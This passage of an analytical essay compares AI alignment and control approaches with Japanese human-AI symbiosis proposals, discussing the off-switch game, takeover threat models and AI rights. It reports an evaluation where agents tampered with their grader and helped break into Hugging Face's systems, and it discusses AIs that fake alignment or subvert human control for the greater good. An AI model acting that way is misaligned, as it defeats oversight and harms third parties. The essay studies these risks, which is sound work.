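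A simplified version of the "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed in 2017, shows where that reason comes from. Suppose that a machine has a plan with probability *p* of being worth 10 points to its owner, and that the plan otherwise costs the owner 10 points. Going ahead without asking is worth 20*p* − 10 on average. If the machine asks first, and the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the average is 10*p* − 10*e*. Asking is better than going ahead whenever

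*e* < 1 − *p*,

which means whenever the owner is less likely to be wrong than the machine is.

| Machine's chance of being right | Value of going ahead | Value of asking an owner who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 |

A superintelligence that judged people's preferences better than they did would stop asking them what they wanted. This would matter little if its judgement were sound, because it would still be working for them. But a superintelligence that was confident and mistaken would also stop asking, and its owner could no longer correct it.

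Russell does want human control to last. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) quotes his question, "How can humans maintain control over AI — forever?", and sides with two critics. Ward replies that unjust repression often leads to revolution. Totschnig argues that trying to keep an AGI under control could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, because even a short period in which each side could hurt the other might push them into war. Both objections apply best to a machine whose goals already differ from ours, whereas Russell's machine, if anyone managed to build it, would have no goals of its own.

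### Alignment at AI companies

Companies combine obedience with good values in different proportions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, including the values and wisdom to behave safely and do good. Anthropic also asks the models not to undermine human oversight "during the current phase of development", so it does not present this degree of oversight as permanent. *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of the constitution, says that a model may disagree but shouldn't actively resist when people with the proper authority tell it to stop, and it distinguishes this from blind obedience.

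A comment on the forum post *Claude's New Constitution* contrasts this with OpenAI's strategy, which it sums up as "just make the models obey orders". The commenter knows people who prefer OpenAI's approach because a model with long-term goals might decide that it had to subvert human control for the greater good. However, a model that only follows orders is as dangerous as whoever gives them.

### Whether "control paradigm" is a fair description

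According to Yamakawa and colleagues, the control paradigm aims to keep AI under human control through external constraints and a hierarchy of supervisors, using values that people define in advance. This is a fair description of isolating an AI or training it to obey. It fits Anthropic's approach less well. It also fits Russell's less well, because his machine has to learn people's values instead of having them defined in advance. It does not fit Friendly AI, which assumes that human command will end.

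Friendly AI is closer to emergent machine ethics (EME) than to an off switch. Yudkowsky calls extrapolated volition an "initial dynamic", a starting point that may rewrite itself, much like the groundwork in EME. Both plans would give up human control of the machine. Yudkowsky's AI would keep referring to what people would want, but the ethics of an AI society would depend on how its members interacted. If the members found that ignoring people worked well for them, nothing in the process would lead them to consider people again.

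The broad label also leads to a questionable criticism. In the 2024 proposal for Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS), Yamakawa calls machine ethics and value alignment important but "insufficient to control advanced AI fully". Yudkowsky would probably have agreed and not seen this as an objection, because he didn't want alignment to provide control. A more damaging criticism is that nobody knows how to build a reliably friendly superintelligence, or how to make an AI society reliably kind to humans, so it applies to both approaches.

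### Where they disagree

The table compares Friendly AI and Russell's approach with the Japanese proposals.

| Question | Friendly AI | Russell | Japanese proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the first superintelligence be aligned? | Yes, because nobody could correct it later | Yes, in a way that lets people correct it | Preferably, but other AIs might restrain it |
| One agent or many? | Mostly plans for one | Starts with one machine and one person | Many |
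| Whose interests count? | Humans', as they would see them on reflection | Humans' | Humans' and AIs' |
| What should people work on now? | Goals that survive self-modification | Machines that learn preferences | Ethics among AIs, mutual monitoring and human adaptation |

The case for aligning the first superintelligence is that humans could lose control suddenly and permanently. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom warn that the change from human to machine control could be sudden. If the software for human-level AI is hard to write, a great deal of cheap computing power may be available by the time someone succeeds, and the AI could copy itself onto that hardware. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a school of thought which holds that switching on an unaligned superintelligence is irreversible, because people could never regain control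 or change its goals.

Yamakawa suggests that other AIs could restrain a superintelligence when people no longer can. Suppose that five companies each build a superintelligence, and that each has an independent 80% chance of being friendly. The chance that all five are friendly is only 33%, but the chance that at least three are is 94%. Having many AIs is therefore safer than having one if a friendly majority can restrain the rest, but more dangerous if a single unfriendly AI can cause a catastrophe. As with the immune system's monitors, shared mistakes would weaken the protection, lowering the chance of a friendly majority from 94% towards 80%.

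The proposals differ more clearly in how they treat the welfare of AIs. Under Yudkowsky's plan, it counts if people would want it to count after careful thought. Yamakawa and colleagues include the well-being of AI among the aims of PSS from the start. Someone who believes that AIs can suffer may find the PSS approach fairer, but protecting people could then conflict with the aim of AI well-being.

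The disagreement over research is mostly about emphasis. Yamakawa writes that PSS incorporates value alignment and adds to it. The most distinctive addition is research on how people could find purpose and keep their cultures alive under a superintelligence, a question that neither Yudkowsky's technical programme nor Russell's is designed to answer.

### The objection that symbiosis presupposes alignment

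When Yamakawa announced the manifesto on the forum LessWrong, a reader replied that equal coexistence with a superintelligence "would require solving the alignment problem, or the control problem". Otherwise, the reader wrote, the superintelligence would eventually do something that people consider catastrophic.

The argument starts from the premise that a superintelligence could destroy humanity. If it never does, either something prevents it, in which case someone has solved the control problem, or it doesn't want to, in which case someone has solved alignment or been very lucky. On this view, symbiosis describes a successful outcome, and the manifesto gives no separate way to achieve it.

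The argument leaves out bargains. Most shopkeepers neither love nor control their customers, but the two sides get along because each has something the other wants and the police would respond to a robbery. A superintelligence that needed people, or feared other AIs that protected them, might leave them alone without caring about them. But a bargain has to hold for as long as people want to survive. If each year there were a 1% chance that the bargain would stop being worthwhile for the AI, there would be a 63% chance of this happening within a century. And if other AIs enforce the bargain, someone still has to make those AIs willing to protect people.

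Another reader defended the manifesto, taking it to imply that people should spend more on alignment and control. This reader did not think that coexistence had to be equal, and saw symbiosis research as meant for worlds in which superintelligence arrives neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned. The reader thought such worlds were likely enough to deserve attention, and that the research might preserve some human flourishing in them or avoid suffering on a vast scale.

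This defence is more modest than the announcement, which calls for equal coexistence. It is also more convincing, because it doesn't require anyone to give up on alignment. How much it achieves depends on what the AI between the two extremes is like.

### An AI that doesn't care about people

An indifferent AI could harm people without wanting to. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down what people say about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found 14 chains from 12 speakers that end with a misaligned superintelligence eliminating or displacing humanity. The speakers commonly argue that most possible goals leave no place for humans, and that instrumental convergence would make such an AI compete with people.

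Most of the symbiosis programme would fail against such an AI. Appeals to trust or shared history would have no effect unless they changed what the AI could gain. People could still make themselves useful, stay out of its way, or make themselves harder to attack. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* records that participants in the first public dialogue on the manifesto suggested better cybersecurity and wider distribution of power, so that AI would have less incentive to attack. These measures could delay an attack. But once the AI could do everything people do and easily take whatever they owned, the objection would be right that only control or alignment would have saved them.

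### An AI that cares a little

If a superintelligence cared about people even slightly, that could make an enormous difference to them. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output (about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts). A superintelligence that had spread through the solar system could leave people all of Earth's sunlight and lose almost nothing, but if it were indifferent to them, it would have no reason to do so.

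The early years would be more dangerous, because the AI would not yet have the rest of the solar system and would want the same land and power stations as people. Research on symbiosis could help by working out how people can live on less land, or by producing an agreement that avoids a destructive fight. An AI with only slight concern for people might then find it easy to let them stay. People would also need to influence what kind of concern it had, since an AI could be fond of people and still confine them, as humans do with many pandas in zoos.

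The reply to the objection works for this AI only because somebody has already given it some concern for people. Coexistence requires some alignment, though perhaps much less than Friendly AI was meant to provide.

Yudkowsky's work suggests a reason to doubt that partial success would look like this. In one of his examples, an AI trained to make humans smile fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Its makers came close to describing something they valued, but the result contains no kindness. If most near misses are like that, few outcomes fall between alignment and disaster, and symbiosis research would be of little use.

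### Why some alignment may not be enough

Lo and Zhao (2026) model a similar problem mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, asking whether natural selection among AIs would favour helping people. Copies of an AI that share the same technology form a lineage, and each copy either helps people or spends all its resources on replication. Helping slows the lineage's growth. But a common fault can disable many copies at once, and people may prefer to restore the ones that helped them, so helping can improve a lineage's chance of recovery.

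An example with invented numbers shows how this works. In a normal generation, selfish copies double and helpful copies grow by half. In one generation in ten, a fault disables every copy, and people restore all the helpful ones and none of the others. If a share *f* of copies is helpful, the lineage's long-run growth rate per generation is

0.9 ln(2 − 0.5*f*) + 0.1 ln *f*,

which is highest when *f* is 0.4. A lineage with no helpful copies grows faster until the first fault, which wipes it out. If some copies can recover without people, helping becomes less valuable.

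| Disabled copies that can recover without people | Share of helpful copies that selection favours |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 17.5% |
| 31% or more | 0% |

If humans needed half of the copies to be helpful in order to survive, they would die out even in the best of these cases. Lo and Zhao likewise conclude that, in general, selection can favour some alignment without favouring enough for humans to survive.

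They also find that AI's dependence on people protects them even when there is too little alignment for the human population to grow. If AI can't restore itself, a shrinking human population restores fewer copies of it, so the AI population falls and does less harm. Under their assumptions, such an AI can't drive the human population to zero. This is another argument for keeping AI dependent on people for as long as possible.

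In their model, strong penalties can favour AIs that merely appear aligned, and alignment established through control gradually erodes once the restrictions end. These results support Yamakawa's doubts about control. But values that people instil and then leave to develop, as EME intends, could erode for the same reason unless AIs continued to benefit from helping people. The model doesn't include AIs that plan ahead, as a superintelligence would.

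### Many services and cooperating agents

Takahashi's and Yamakawa's world of many AIs resembles the one Eric Drexler described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argued that AI could surpass humans in every field as a large collection of services, including services that develop new ones, without any single agent in charge. Unlike Yamakawa's digital life forms, these services have no need to survive, because each does a bounded task and then stops.

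A recent incident shows that giving AIs bounded tasks isn't enough to keep them within bounds. Lo and Zhao recount a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Research on cooperative AI, which Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), overlaps with Yamakawa's work on peace and on emergent ethics. It studies how agents can understand one another, communicate, make commitments and build institutions, often using the same game theory. But it mostly aims to help people and their machines solve problems together, and its researchers also treat collusion between AIs as a danger. For example, two companies' pricing agents could learn to cooperate to keep prices high,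 at their customers' expense. The Japanese papers pay much more attention to conflict among AIs than to collusion, although the immune system's test cases about insurance fraud do address it.

### Rights and contracts

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) answers the LessWrong objection most directly, because it doesn't assume that anyone has solved alignment. It argues that people and a misaligned AI could each have reason to strike first, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could gain more from continued trade than from a fight.

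In a comment on Yamakawa's forum version of the PSS proposal, Okamoto also calls AI rights an important part of reducing existential risk, from a different perspective than conventional alignment. But Salib and Goldstein want rights that make AIs active in the economy, and justify them on grounds of human safety. The rights Okamoto first proposed let an AI stop working and are mainly for its own benefit.

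Trade protects people only if they earn enough from it to live. If an AI could do an hour of human work for half a cent of electricity, nobody would pay a person much more than half a cent for it. People would then need something like Miller's universal basic capital to live on.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is closer to the manifesto. It argues that nobody can reliably enforce a ban on superintelligence and that containment produces deception, so the remaining option is a social contract that gives humans and AIs rights and obligations. Like Yamakawa's treaty, the contract needs a means of enforcement once one party is far stronger.

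### Growing together and being looked after

Yamakawa and his co-authors name two English-language works as theoretical foundations for symbiosis. In one of them, *Organic Alignment* (2025), Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin of the company Softmax compare cooperating AIs to the cells of a body. Their idea of alignment among peers is very close to EME. Yamakawa and his co-authors complain that *Organic Alignment* hardly mentions dangers from humans, such as nuclear war and bioterrorism, which they would like a friendly superintelligence to manage. The comparison to cells is more worrying, because a healthy body replaces hundreds of billions of cells a day and few people would want to belong to a society that treated its members as so replaceable.

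Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology, argues in *After Alignment* (2023) that AI should not simply reflect what humans want, and imagines intelligence developing on a planetary scale. Like the Japanese group, he doubts that humans should be at the centre. But Yamakawa usually favours a less human-centred ethics because he hopes it will help humans survive, while Bratton's main subject is what intelligence could become.

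Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, suggested in August 2025 that developers give AI maternal instincts. He doubted that people could keep a more intelligent AI submissive, but pointed out that a baby can influence its mother. *Eigenism* (2026) similarly notes that adults willingly reorganise their lives around an infant. It proposes bonds between particular people and particular AIs that could grow into a shared political order.

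Hinton agrees with Yamakawa that human dominance over AI won't last, but the mother and baby in his analogy are not equal partners, and building a maternal instinct into AI would be a form of alignment. The roles are reversed in the life revolution paper, where humans are the loving parents and digital life is the child. Mothers evolved to care for their babies because babies carry their genes, but developers would have to create that concern in AI some other way.

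### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI ever rebelled. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can neglect people more easily, and those who have lost influence find it harder to demand it back. Similarly, a government funded mostly by oil can often ignore its citizens for longer than one that depends on taxes.

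This is consistent with Yamakawa's expectation that people will be safest while AI needs them. It also shows that satisfying the LessWrong objection would not be enough, because even if AIs faithfully obeyed their owners, the world could still have no place for most people. But Kulveit and colleagues want people to preserve their influence over institutions, and Yamakawa's plan to move from human-led to AI-led governance would hand much of that influence to AI.

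### Whether planning for failure makes it more likely

A plan for living with superintelligence after control fails could weaken efforts to prevent that failure. It might attract researchers who would otherwise have worked on alignment, reassure governments, or give a company an excuse to build something it can't control.

Suppose, for illustration, that control has a 50% chance of failing and that people would survive 5% of such failures. Their overall chance of survival would be 52.5%. If symbiosis research doubled survival after a failure to 10%, but complacency about control raised the chance of failure to 52%, the overall chance would rise to 53.2%. If complacency raised the chance of failure to 53%, the overall chance would fall to 52.3%, so an increase of less than three percentage points would be enough to cancel the benefit.

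The Japanese group is too small to divert many researchers, and it works on symbiosis within an organisation that also promotes alignment. Yamakawa presents PSS as insurance, calling it "humanity's last bastion of survival", without asking anyone to stop working on control.

But a last bastion is useful only if people also maintain the defenses before it, and EME's claim that control is infeasible gives them a reason not to. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) takes an equally strong position in English, presenting a choice between pretending that control is possible and accepting its limits, which leaves out working on control while preparing for it to fail. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) avoids this problem by combining external oversight with AI that develops an understanding of human values, while human values adapt too.

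The insurance argument also works better for some measures than for others. Stronger cybersecurity and decentralised services would be useful whether or not control failed, so people could adopt them without accepting Yamakawa's pessimism. Helping a superintelligence improve faster, or trying to earn its trust by giving up the power to correct it, would make failure more likely or harder to repair, so these measures make sense only if he is right.

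### How much the two groups have talked

Researchers abroad have so far offered little criticism of the proposals. Between January 2024 and August 2025, Yamakawa published seven posts about them on LessWrong, where much of the English-language debate takes place. The posts drew five comments in total, including one by his co-author Okamoto. The manifesto's announcement received two comments.

The two groups came into closer contact in 2026, mostly through joint work. Examples include the machine ethics workshop in Singapore and *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), a paper by researchers from institutions including the AI Alignment Network, several Japanese universities and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. It describes the dominant approach to alignment as "unilateral control" and proposes mutual adaptation instead. In its mathematical model, learning agents have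 an extra incentive to make their shared beliefs fit together, but they can settle into several stable clusters, so different worldviews can coexist. The immediate problem it addresses is political polarisation, and its model of agents learning to accommodate one another's views doesn't show how people could bargain with a superintelligence.

No leading advocate of control or alignment is known to have published a detailed reply to the Japanese proposals in 2026. Lo and Zhao's review of related work covers mutualism between humans and AI, machines that outgrow their dependence on people, and cooperation that evolves without anyone planning it, but doesn't mention Yamakawa or Takahashi.
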